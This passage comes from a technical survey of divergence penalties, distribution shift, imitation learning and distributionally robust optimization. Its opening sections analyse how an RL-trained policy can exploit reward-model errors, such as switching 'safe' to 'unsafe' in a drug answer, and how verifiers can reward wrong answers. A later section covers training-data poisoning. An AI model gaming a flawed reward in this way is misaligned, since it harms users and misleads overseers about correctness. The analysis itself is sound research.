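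The win rates also don't show which reward errors the penalty controls. A guarantee is possible if, after each partial response, the reward model's expected error is Lipschitz in the next token's embedding with constant $L$, when the reference policy writes everything after that token. The difference in average error between the two policies is then at most $L$ times the sum of the exact token-by-token Wasserstein distances, averaged over the new policy's responses. If $\alpha\ge L$, any improvement in the penalized objective over the reference policy is therefore also an improvement in true reward.

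But the assumption can easily fail, because tokens with similar embeddings can have very different consequences. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" are at distance 0.1 in an answer about a drug, and the reward model wrongly scores "unsafe" 0.2 higher. The Wasserstein penalty for switching from "safe" to "unsafe" is only $0.1\alpha$, so any weight $\alpha$ below 2 lets the policy switch completely. If the reference policy gives "unsafe" probability 0.001, a complete switch has a KL divergence of 6.9, and a KL weight of 0.1 is enough to prevent most of it. Similar problems can arise with doses, dates and the comparison signs in computer code. The Wasserstein penalty for rewording is small, which is useful only where rewording also has little effect on the reward model's errors.

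### Clipped penalties and new labels

The log ratio for a rare response can be extreme and make training unstable, so developers often clip it to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) divide the error in the estimated objective into three parts. One comes from having a limited number of prompts and responses, and its bound is proportional to $1+2\alpha\tau$. Another comes from clipping, and more data doesn't reduce it. A larger $\tau$ therefore raises the bound on the sampling error but reduces the error from clipping.

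The third part is the reward model's error on the new policy's responses. Tang and colleagues bound it by $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, as in the argument for chi-squared, where $C$ now also covers changes in the prompts. A KL penalty, clipped or not, doesn't keep $C$ small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha=0.05$, the optimal policy under an exact KL penalty can make a response up to $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times more likely.

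Clipping also limits the penalty for an improbable response. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=5$, the penalty stays between −0.5 and 0.5. So if one response's proxy reward is more than 1 above all the others, always producing it scores better than never producing it, however improbable it is under the reference policy.

Collecting new human judgments during training corrects the reward model on the responses the policy now produces. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this approach for a large family of penalties that includes KL and χPO's combined penalty. In each round, people compare responses from the two latest policies. If the true reward is one of finitely many candidates, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only like $\log T$. The paper measures this shortfall against the best policy for the penalized objective, which may be far from the policy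 with the highest true reward.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Many recent models learn mathematics and programming from automatic checks instead of human judgments. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two successful training recipes of this kind that omit the KL penalty. It also argues that a KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy but does not fix the proxy.

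In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study verifiers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. The reward can rise while correctness falls. For example, if the verifier accepts 60% of answers at first and 80% later, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, correct answers fall from 54% to 48% of the total.

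In this setting, every accepted answer to a prompt gets the same reward, so with an exact KL penalty the optimal policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference policy gives a correct answer 20% of the time and an accepted wrong one 5% of the time, these probabilities approach 80% and 20% as $\alpha$ goes to 0. A chi-squared penalty gives the same proportions. Real training can do worse, because an update that makes correct answers more likely may increase the probability of accepted errors by a larger factor.

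Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the policy and the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If correct answers and accepted errors were swapped, the training record would be the same, so a change that helps in one case would hurt in the other. They show that this limit also applies to regularization. They propose checking some accepted answers independently and using the results to adjust training. In a test with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, even though the checks covered only some of the responses.

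## Errors when training and deployment data differ

A predictor often has to work on data unlike its training data, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or a delivery robot moves to a new city. Let $P$ be the distribution of training inputs (the *source*) and $Q$ the distribution of inputs in deployment (the *target*). The shift from $P$ to $Q$ can be large in TV but small in $W_1$, or the reverse.

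### Brighter images and rare new inputs

Suppose a new camera raises the brightness of every pixel by 0.01, where black is 0 and white is 1. If every training image has a completely black pixel, none of the new images has one, so the TV distance is 1. $W_1$ is 0.01 if we measure the distance between two images by the average difference between their pixels.

Suppose a fraud detector is deployed on the same payments it was trained on, except that one in 1,000 is larger by a million dollars. The TV distance is at most 0.001, but $W_1$ is 1,000 dollars.

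For the payments, the TV bound guarantees that the detector's error rate rises by at most 0.001, however badly it handles the new payments. It gives no guarantee about an unbounded loss, such as the average error in dollars, which can rise by 1,000. For the images, the TV bound allows the error rate to go from 0 to 1. $W_1$ limits the increase in average loss only if the loss is Lipschitz in the image, and classification error isn't, because it jumps at the boundary between two classes.

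A *margin* repairs this. Suppose the classifier gives each class a score, and let $m$ be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so that the classifier is wrong only if $m\le0$. If the labels move with the images and $m$ is Lipschitz in the image with constant $L$, then for every $t>0$

$$\text{target error}\le P(m<t)+\frac{L}{t}\,W_1 .$$

The proof replaces the error's jump at $m=0$ with a ramp that falls from 1 at $m=0$ to 0 at $m=t$. The ramp is never below the error, and it is Lipschitz in the image with constant $L/t$. With $L=5$ and $t=0.5$, the error rate on the brighter images is at most the share of training images whose margin is below 0.5, plus 0.1.

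### Changed inputs and changed labels

The labels may also change. Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the probabilities that input $x$ has label 1 in the source and the target, and let $h(x)$ be the predictor's estimate. Define the source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ as the average of $\lvert h-f_S\rvert$ under $P$, and the target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ as the average of $\lvert h-f_T\rvert$ under $Q$.

By the triangle inequality, $\lvert h-f_T\rvert$ is at most $\lvert h-f_S\rvert+\lvert f_S-f_T\rvert$. Since $\lvert h-f_S\rvert$ lies between 0 and 1, averaging it under $Q$ instead of $P$ changes the result by at most TV. Therefore

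$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\mathbb{E}_Q\lvert f_S-f_T\rvert .$$

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a version with a smaller distance in place of TV, and shows that the last average can be taken under $P$ or $Q$, whichever gives the smaller value.

A learner usually has labeled data from the source but only unlabeled data from the target, so it can't estimate the label term. It also can't estimate TV without further assumptions.

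### A distance limited to the classifiers in use

Ben-David and others solved the second problem in 2007 by comparing $P$ and $Q$ only on the events that matter for a given class $\mathcal H$ of yes-or-no classifiers. These are the events that two classifiers in the class disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\lvert P(h\ne h')-Q(h\ne h')\rvert .$$

Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal H$ with the smallest total error on source and target together, and let $\lambda$ be that total. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+Q(h\ne h^*)$. Replacing $Q$ with $P$ in the last term costs at most $d_{\mathcal H}$. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $P(h\ne h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Together,

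$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

(Zhao and colleagues print half the distance here, which fits an older definition that is twice as large.)

For example, suppose each classifier on the number line outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Two of these classifiers disagree on an interval, so $d_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same interval. If $P$ is uniform and $Q$ is the striped distribution with 200 stripes, TV is ½ but $d_{\mathcal H}$ is 0.005. With 10,000 unlabeled inputs from each distribution, the learner can estimate $d_{\mathcal H}$ to within 0.06 with probability at least 95%.

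In general, samples are enough to estimate $d_{\mathcal H}$ if $\mathcal H$ has a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Sample frequencies are then close to the true probabilities for all the disagreement events at once. If $\mathcal H$ contains every classifier, $d_{\mathcal H}$ equals TV and has the same estimation problem.

The Wasserstein version restricts the functions by smoothness instead. If $h$ and $f_S$ are Lipschitz with constants $L_h$ and $L_f$, then $\lvert h-f_S\rvert$ is Lipschitz with constant at most $L_h+L_f$, and

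$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+(L_h+L_f)\,W_1(P,Q)+\mathbb{E}_Q\lvert f_S-f_T\rvert .$$

This assumes that the true label probabilities change gradually with the input, which fails wherever two classes meet at a sharp boundary. Developers can more easily make the predictor smooth, by limiting $L_h$ during training.

### Matched inputs with opposite labels

These bounds inspired a popular method of *domain adaptation*. It trains a representation $g$ that maps inputs to features with the same distribution in the source and the target, and a classifier that does well on the source features. The distance term is then zero under every metric.

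Zhao and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 3/2 is always right on both. Suppose $g$ adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, but label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any answer a classifier gives for a feature is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and reducing the source error increases the target error.

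The representation has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and the learner can't detect this without target labels. If $g$ instead mapped each target input $x$ to $2-x$, the features would have the same distribution as before, but the labels would match and one classifier would be right everywhere. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same point about data without overlap, where the learner can't tell the best case from the worst from what it observes.

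A theorem of Mémoli and colleagues doesn't help here either. It bounds how much the best achievable loss changes between two learning problems. In this example, the best achievable loss on the features is 0 in both, but the classifier that achieves it in the source is always wrong in the target.

Matching features can also do harm when class frequencies differ between the source and the target. If the features match exactly, any classifier that uses them predicts label 1 equally often in both. If label 1 has frequency 0.5 in one and 0.9 in the other, the source and target errors must add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their bound is weaker here, at 0.07, but it also covers features that match only approximately. They then trained a network to adapt between datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers, where digit frequencies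 differ. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a problem in which matching source and target features gives an accuracy of at most 20%, although ordinary training on the source data would have worked on the target data. Matching features is therefore safe only when there is reason to believe that matched features have the same labels.

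### Planning with a learned model

A *world model* predicts the next state of an environment, and a planner applies it repeatedly to see where a policy leads. After the first step, the model's inputs are its own predictions, so errors can build up.

Let rewards depend on the state and lie between 0 and 1, with discount factor $\beta$. Suppose that in every state, under a fixed policy, the model's distribution of the next state is within $\tau$ of the true one in TV. Start the real process and the model in the same state. As long as they agree, we can couple them so that they also agree after the next step with probability at least $1-\tau$. They still agree after $n$ steps with probability at least $1-n\tau$, so the error in the policy's value is at most

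$$\sum_{n=0}^\infty\beta^n n\tau=\frac{\beta\tau}{(1-\beta)^2} .$$

With $\beta=0.9$ and $\tau=0.01$, this is 0.9 out of a possible total of 10. The error can grow with the square of the horizon, since $1/(1-\beta)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this growth as a major problem in learning models.

For a model that always places a robot a millimeter too far to the left, $\tau$ can be 1 and the bound is useless. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use $W_1$ instead. Let $w$ be the largest one-step error in $W_1$, and let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the transition rule (the model's or the true one, whichever is smaller). If the two state distributions are $\delta$ apart, then one step later they are at most $K\delta+w$ apart, because the dynamics multiply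 the old error by at most $K$ and the model adds a new one. After $n$ steps the distance is at most $w(1+K+\dots+K^{n-1})$. If the reward is Lipschitz with constant $L$, discounting and adding up gives

$$\text{value error}\le\frac{\beta L w}{(1-\beta)(1-\beta K)}\qquad\text{if }\beta K<1 .$$

When $K>1$, the error in the state grows like $K^n$ while the discount shrinks like $\beta^n$, so the sum is finite only if $\beta K<1$. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in general, because the value error equals the bound when the true next state is $Ks$, the model predicts $Ks+w$, the reward is $Ls$ and the starting state is 0. The table shows the size of the bound for $\beta=0.9$.

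| $K$ | $\beta K$ | Value error, as a multiple of $Lw$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 900 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | no finite bound |

The TV bound needs no such condition, because two processes in the same state have the same future, while processes in nearby states can move apart. Noise can also make the TV bound small when the model's predictions are slightly off. Suppose the next state has Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model has the correct noise but a mean that is off by at most $w$. The smoothing bound then gives $\tau\le w/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. With $w=0.001$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the TV bound limits the value error to 0.36 even if $K$ is large.

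Asadi and colleagues also tested which distance best predicts the value error, using 100,000 random processes with ten states. $W_1$ predicted it best when each state's reward was the state's number, so neighboring states had similar rewards, but had no advantage when the rewards were random. In two simulated control tasks, they limited the model's Lipschitz constant by restricting its weights. An intermediate limit led to the best policies.

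The value bound covers processes with a single action. If a policy chooses actions based on the state, $K$ has to describe the environment and the policy together, and a policy that switches abruptly between actions can make $K$ infinite.

### A bound for deployed agents

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply $W_1$ to an agent that trains in one environment and acts in another. They compare the long-run value of the agent's actions in the two, summed over the $H$ steps of an episode. The difference is at most

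$$LH\,W_1^{\text{start}}+H^2L(L_p+1)\,W_1^{\text{step}},$$

where the two distances compare the initial states and the one-step transitions, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the long-run value.

This bound grows only quadratically with the horizon and needs no condition like $\beta K<1$. But the proof assumes that the distance between the two state distributions rises by at most $L_p W_1^{\text{step}}$ in each step, so existing errors never multiply. In the example with $Ks$ and $Ks+w$, this assumption requires an $L_p$ of about 27 for $K=1.2$ and $H=20$, and about 260,000 for $K=2$. The exponential growth in Asadi and colleagues' bound therefore remains in $L_p$, and $L$ can grow in the same way.

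In Qian and colleagues' experiments on two small grid worlds, the training environment replaced up to 70% of the agent's actions with random ones, and the deployment environment replaced none. The performance gap grew with the share of replaced actions. This agrees with the theory but doesn't favor $W_1$ over TV, because replacing a share $q$ of the actions also changes each transition distribution by at most $q$ in TV.

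### Imitation and the learner's own mistakes

In *behavior cloning*, a learner fits a policy to an expert's demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning. Here the learner's own mistakes cause the shift, by leading it to states that the expert never visited. (A deployed model can also change the people it makes predictions about, which a later section covers.)

Suppose there are finitely many actions, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of a demonstration. Over $H$ steps, the learner leaves the expert's path with probability at most $H\varepsilon$. If it does, it loses at most $H$ in reward, so the expected loss is at most $H^2\varepsilon$.

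Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtain a better result by comparing whole paths. Let the expert be deterministic, let the total reward lie between 0 and $R$, and let $c$ be the probability that the learner would copy every action in a given demonstration. The TV distance between the learner's paths and the expert's is the average of $1-c$. The squared Hellinger distance is the average of $2(1-\sqrt c)$, which is at least as large. The learner therefore loses at most $R$ times the squared Hellinger distance. (Foster and colleagues prove this with an extra factor of 4.)

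Training with the log loss makes that distance small. If the expert's policy is one of $N$ candidates, the squared Hellinger distance after $n$ demonstrations is at most $2\log(N/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the loss in reward for a deterministic expert is at most 0.2% of $R$, however long the task is. If the expert's policy is randomized, TV is bounded only by the Hellinger distance, not by its square, and the bound on the loss rises to 4.5% of $R$.

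With continuous actions, the argument fails at the first step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider learning a Lipschitz function on an interval from $n$ exact samples. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the expert's action but generally never matches it exactly, so the TV error stays at 1 even as the distance between the actions shrinks.

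A small distance between actions is enough if the long-run cost is Lipschitz in the action under the learner's policy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can fail even in very stable systems, where the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially whether or not the expert is in control. For any method that returns a smooth deterministic policy, there is such a system in which the error in the learner's actions after $H$ steps grows at least like $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps. If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor can be $2^H$ for every learning method.

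The proof uses two systems with two coordinates each. The first coordinate is always 0 in the relevant demonstrations, so the two systems look identical there. Copying the expert's response to the second coordinate cancels the interaction that kept the first coordinate stable. If the learner's response to the first coordinate is $a$ times its value, each step multiplies that coordinate by $1.5+a$ in one system and by $a-0.875$ in the other. The best compromise is $a=-0.3125$, which makes errors grow by 19% per step in both systems. An initial error of 0.001 reaches 0.17 after 30 steps.

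These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found that the loss, relative to the range of rewards, did not grow with the horizon.

### Noise as a repair

Adding Gaussian noise to the learner's actions doesn't prevent the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem also covers policies with noise that doesn't depend on the state, because two runs with the same noise still move apart. Adding noise to the demonstrations works better. In the two-system example, this noise moves the first coordinate away from 0. The expert then responds with −1.5 times the coordinate's value in one system and 0.875 times its value in the other, so the learner can tell which response to copy.

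*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding noise while the expert acts prevents errors from growing exponentially if the expert's policy makes the system stable. In a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as repeatedly asking the expert to correct the learner. If the system is stable even without the expert, the learner can instead predict several actions at once and carry them out without checking the state, which stops errors in the state from affecting the next few actions.

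In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) study robots that round continuous actions to a finite set, which makes the log loss usable again. They show that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the rounded policy is continuous in TV as a function of the state. The learner and the expert can then take exactly the same action with high probability even from slightly different states, and the stable system brings the states back together. Continuity in $W_1$ isn't enough, because it allows a small error in every action.

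Rounding a deterministic policy produces jumps, which violate this condition. The condition holds if the expert's average action is Lipschitz in the state with constant $L$ and its actions have Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around that average. By the smoothing bound, the action distributions in two states a distance $d$ apart then differ by at most $Ld/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ in TV, and rounding can't increase this difference.

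Noise can also make the expert's original plan a bad one. A robot walking along a ledge should keep farther from the edge if its steps are unsteady. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) therefore proposes computing a new expert policy that is optimal with the noise included, instead of adding noise to the original one.

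## Training against the worst distribution nearby

The bounds in the previous section estimate how much a shift can hurt a predictor after training. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) builds the shift into training. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the training data and $f_\theta$ the loss of a predictor with parameters $\theta$. DRO looks for the parameters that minimize the highest expected loss over all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the data:

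$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P:\,d(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P f_\theta .$$

It helps to imagine an adversary who sees $\theta$ and then picks $P$ from this ball.

Scarf introduced the idea in 1958 for a newsvendor who has to order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The adversary could pick any distribution with that mean and variance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) explains that later researchers turned to balls around the data because a ball can shrink as data accumulate. Scarf's set stays large however much the newsvendor learns about demand, because very different distributions can share a mean and variance.

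### The worst loss under different distances

Suppose the data are a point mass at 0 on the real line and the loss is $f(x)=\lvert x\rvert$. The table shows the worst expected loss for a ball of radius $\rho>0$.

| Distance | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)$ or $\chi^2(P\Vert Q)$ | 0 |
| $W_1$ | $\rho$ |
| TV | infinite |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ | infinite |

Suppose $Q$ is a point mass at 0, the loss is $\lvert x\rvert$, and the adversary can choose any $P$ within a distance $\rho > 0$ of $Q$. $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)$ is infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to anything other than 0, so the ball contains only $Q$, whatever its radius. The $W_1$ distance from $Q$ to $P$ is the average of $\lvert x\rvert$ under $P$, so the worst expected loss is $\rho$. Under TV, the adversary can move a fraction $\rho$ of the mass as far away as it likes, so the expected loss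 is unbounded. It is also unbounded under $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$, because the ball then contains every $P$ that leaves a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ at 0, and the rest of the mass can be anywhere.

If the outcome must lie between −1 and 1, the infinite entries become finite and are close to $\rho$ for small $\rho$, but the 0 in the first row remains. For the same reason, a KL or chi-squared ball around a sample contains only reweighted versions of that sample. Training against such a ball can protect a hospital against a change in the mix of patients it already sees. A $W_1$ ball of radius 0.01 covers the brighter camera from the previous section, but a KL or chi-squared ball does not cover it at any radius.

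### Robustness as a penalty

The adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but a *dual* formula often reduces its problem to a search over one or two numbers. For $W_1$ the formula is

$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P f=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl(\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q\sup_z\,[f(z)-\lambda\,d(z,X)]\Bigr).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. For each data point $X$, the adversary chooses the point $z$ where the loss minus the penalty for moving there from $X$ is highest. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and $\lambda=L$, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so the worst expected loss is at most $\mathbb{E}_Q f+L\rho$. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst expected loss equals this bound if $f$ is convex and the outcomes can lie anywhere in Euclidean space.

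Suppose a linear predictor has error $\lvert y-\theta\cdot x\rvert$ and the adversary can move the inputs $x$ but not the labels $y$. Moving an input by one unit changes the error by at most the length of $\theta$, and a move in the right direction increases it by exactly that much. The worst loss is therefore the average error on the data plus $\rho\lVert\theta\rVert$. Statisticians have long added a penalty of this form to discourage large weights, and DRO gives a second justification for it.

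The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is hard to compute, so developers often penalize its gradient instead. The Wasserstein distance with squared costs, $W_2$, leads to such a penalty. For a smooth loss and a small radius, the worst loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_Q f+\rho\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2},$$

because the adversary moves each point uphill, and farther where the slope is steeper. *Adversarial training*, in which developers train a network on inputs they have altered slightly to raise its loss, rests on the same idea.

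Under chi-squared, the adversary can only reweight. By the Chapman–Robbins bound, the worst loss is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_Q f+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_Q(f)} .$$

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of its data, so its loss has a standard deviation of 0.3. With $\rho=0.01$, the worst error rate is 13%. The adversary reaches it by making every misclassified example 1.3 times as likely and every other example about 3% less likely.

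For KL, the formula of Donsker and Varadhan gives a worst loss of

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\bigl(\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_Q e^{f/\lambda}\bigr),$$

and the worst distribution weights each example in proportion to $e^{f/\lambda}$. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same exponential form, with reward in place of loss. For a small radius, the result is again a variance penalty, with $2\rho$ in place of $\rho$.

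The robust problem can be easier to solve than one with the variance penalty added directly. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the penalty can make a convex training problem nonconvex and very hard to solve, whereas taking the worst case over a ball preserves convexity.

Under TV, the adversary takes a fraction $\rho$ of the mass from the examples with the lowest loss and moves it to wherever the loss is highest. The result depends on the maximum of $f$ over all possible outcomes, and a sample may contain no information about where that maximum is.

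### How large the ball has to be

If the ball contains the true distribution with probability 95%, then with that probability the worst loss over the ball is at least the true expected loss, for every $\theta$ at once. A developer can therefore use the worst loss as an upper bound on the expected loss of the parameters that robust training selects. Ordinary training tends to select parameters whose loss is understated by the sample, so their loss on new data is usually higher than their loss on the sample.

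But a ball may have to be very large to contain the true distribution. If the true distribution is continuous, no KL or chi-squared ball around the empirical distribution contains it. A $W_1$ ball can, if its radius shrinks no faster than the empirical distribution converges, which happens at a rate of $n^{-1/d}$ in $d\ge3$ dimensions. With 10,000 draws in ten dimensions, this radius is about 0.4, ignoring constants. If the data lie in a cube with sides of length 1, a Lipschitz penalty with this weight could easily outweigh the data.

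Later analyses avoid this rate by asking only that the worst loss exceed the true loss, which can happen even if the truth lies outside the ball. Take a chi-squared ball of radius $3.84/n$. For one fixed $\theta$, the highest and lowest expected losses in the ball are approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_Q f\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f)}{n}},$$

the ends of the ordinary 95% confidence interval for an average. The dimension of the data doesn't appear. Even for discrete data, this is a big saving. If there are 1,000 possible outcomes, the chi-squared divergence between the truth and the sample is typically about $999/n$, so a ball that contains the truth leads to a penalty 16 times larger.

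The loss of a linear predictor depends on the input only through the single number $\theta\cdot x$, so the $W_1$ ball only has to be large enough for one-dimensional data, which requires a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 draws, this reduces the radius from 0.4 to 0.01. Gao (2023) obtained the same rate for more general losses, under conditions on the true distribution.

These arguments apply to one fixed $\theta$. Extending them to the $\theta$ that training selects requires a limit on how rich the class of predictors is, a limit that the containment argument doesn't rely on.

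According to Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), if a Wasserstein radius shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, robust training behaves like ordinary training, because sampling error is much larger than the penalty. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the penalty is much larger than the sampling error. These rates help in choosing a radius only when the training and deployment distributions are the same. A developer who expects images from a new camera needs a radius as large as the resulting shift in the images, however many training images there are.

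### Sample costs in reinforcement learning

In robust reinforcement learning, the adversary changes the environment. For each state and action, it can replace the training distribution of the next state with any distribution within $\rho$ of it. The goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case value.

In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how many samples this takes when a simulator can produce the next state from any state and action. Suppose there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is $\beta$. The table gives the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, ignoring constants and logarithms.

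| Goal | Samples, as a multiple of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ | With $\beta=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | $1/(1-\beta)^3$ | $10^6$ |
| Robust under TV, $\rho=0.1$ | $1/\bigl((1-\beta)^2\rho\bigr)$ | $10^5$ |
| Robust under chi-squared, $\rho=1$ | $1/(1-\beta)^4$ | $10^8$ |

If the total variation radius is below about $1-\beta$, robust learning needs as many samples as ordinary learning. For chi-squared, the upper and lower bounds on the number of samples match only when the radius $\rho$ is near 1. For other radii, they can differ by a factor that is a power of $1/(1-\beta)$.

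It may seem odd that a harder goal takes fewer samples. Under TV, the adversary can send the learner to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at every step. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in worst-case value between the best and worst states. One step of reward adds at most 1 to this difference, and only a share $1-\rho$ of it survives to the next step, so

$$\Delta\le1+\beta(1-\rho)\Delta,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\beta(1-\rho)} .$$

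With $\beta=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$ this is 9.2, compared with 100 in ordinary learning. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities do less harm when the range of values is smaller. But this improvement comes from a change in the goal: the robust learner gives little weight to plans that take much longer than ten steps, even if they would work well in the real environment.

Chi-squared robustness is expensive because it makes rare events important. If an event has probability $p$ in training, the adversary can raise it to

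$$p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)} .$$

With $\rho=1$, the adversary can raise a probability of 0.0001 to 0.010, and a probability of 0.0004 to 0.020. The learner has to tell these two cases apart, but 10,000 samples contain on average one such event in the first case and four in the second. Because the square root isn't Lipschitz near 0, a tiny error in $p$ causes a much larger error in the worst-case probability. Under TV, the adversary adds $\rho$ to $p$, so an error in $p$ stays the same size.

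Learning a robust policy under TV takes few samples only if the learner can sample every state. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves that a learner that has to act in the training environment can fail no matter how many episodes it runs. The proof constructs two environments, each with two states and two actions, and shows that in at least one of them any learner's regret against the best robust policy grows at least in proportion to $\rho$ times the number of episodes.

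Suppose a robot never falls in its training environment, but the adversary can make it fall with probability $\rho$. After a fall, only one of two actions gets the robot up again, and it can't learn which from training. With a simulator, an engineer can start the robot on the floor so that it can learn which action works. The problem also disappears if the robot's actions after a fall make no difference. A KL or chi-squared ball removes the problem too, but only by excluding falls, which leaves the robot unprepared for them.

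### Poisoned data

So far the data have been clean and the adversary has acted afterward. If someone tampers with the training data, the learner sees a distorted version of the clean distribution, and the choice of distance specifies what kind of tampering is allowed. Kuhn and colleagues trace this work to Huber, who in 1964 studied samples from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary one. Later models bound the distortion in TV or in a Wasserstein distance. Under a TV bound, an attacker can replace a few points with anything, while a Wasserstein bound allows them to move many points slightly.

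These attacks call for different estimators. Suppose the clean data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error. The table shows how far an attacker can shift two estimates of the center.

| Attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 1% of the points | no limit | 0.025 |
| Move every point by at most 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
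| Move points by 0.01 on average ($W_1$) | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Replacing 1% of the points can move the median only to what was the 49th or 51st percentile. But an attacker with a $W_1$ budget can use all of it on points near the center. Moving every point between 0 and 0.22 up to 0.22 shifts the whole data set by an average of 0.01 and leaves no data between those values, so the median can move from 0 to 0.22. The mean is a 1-Lipschitz function of the data distribution under $W_1$, so it can't move farther than the budget.

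DRO can make some data poisoning more harmful. Suppose an attacker adds ten falsely labeled examples to a set of 1,000, and the current predictor has loss 1 on those ten and 0 on the others. The worst-case distribution in a chi-squared ball of radius 1 raises their total weight from 1% to 11%, so robust training prioritizes fitting the false labels.

Many estimators in robust statistics do the opposite and optimize for the *best* distribution in the ball. Here a chi-squared radius of 0.0101 is enough to give the ten examples no weight. The same method would also discard ten correct examples from a rare group of users. The losses alone don't distinguish the two cases, so the developer has to decide whether to expect corrupted data or a shift in deployment.

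### Robust preference training

The people who compare a language model's responses may differ from the people who will use it, and preferences change over time. Several methods therefore add an adversary to direct preference optimization (DPO). *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one as a single data point. It considers a KL ball and a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of these points.

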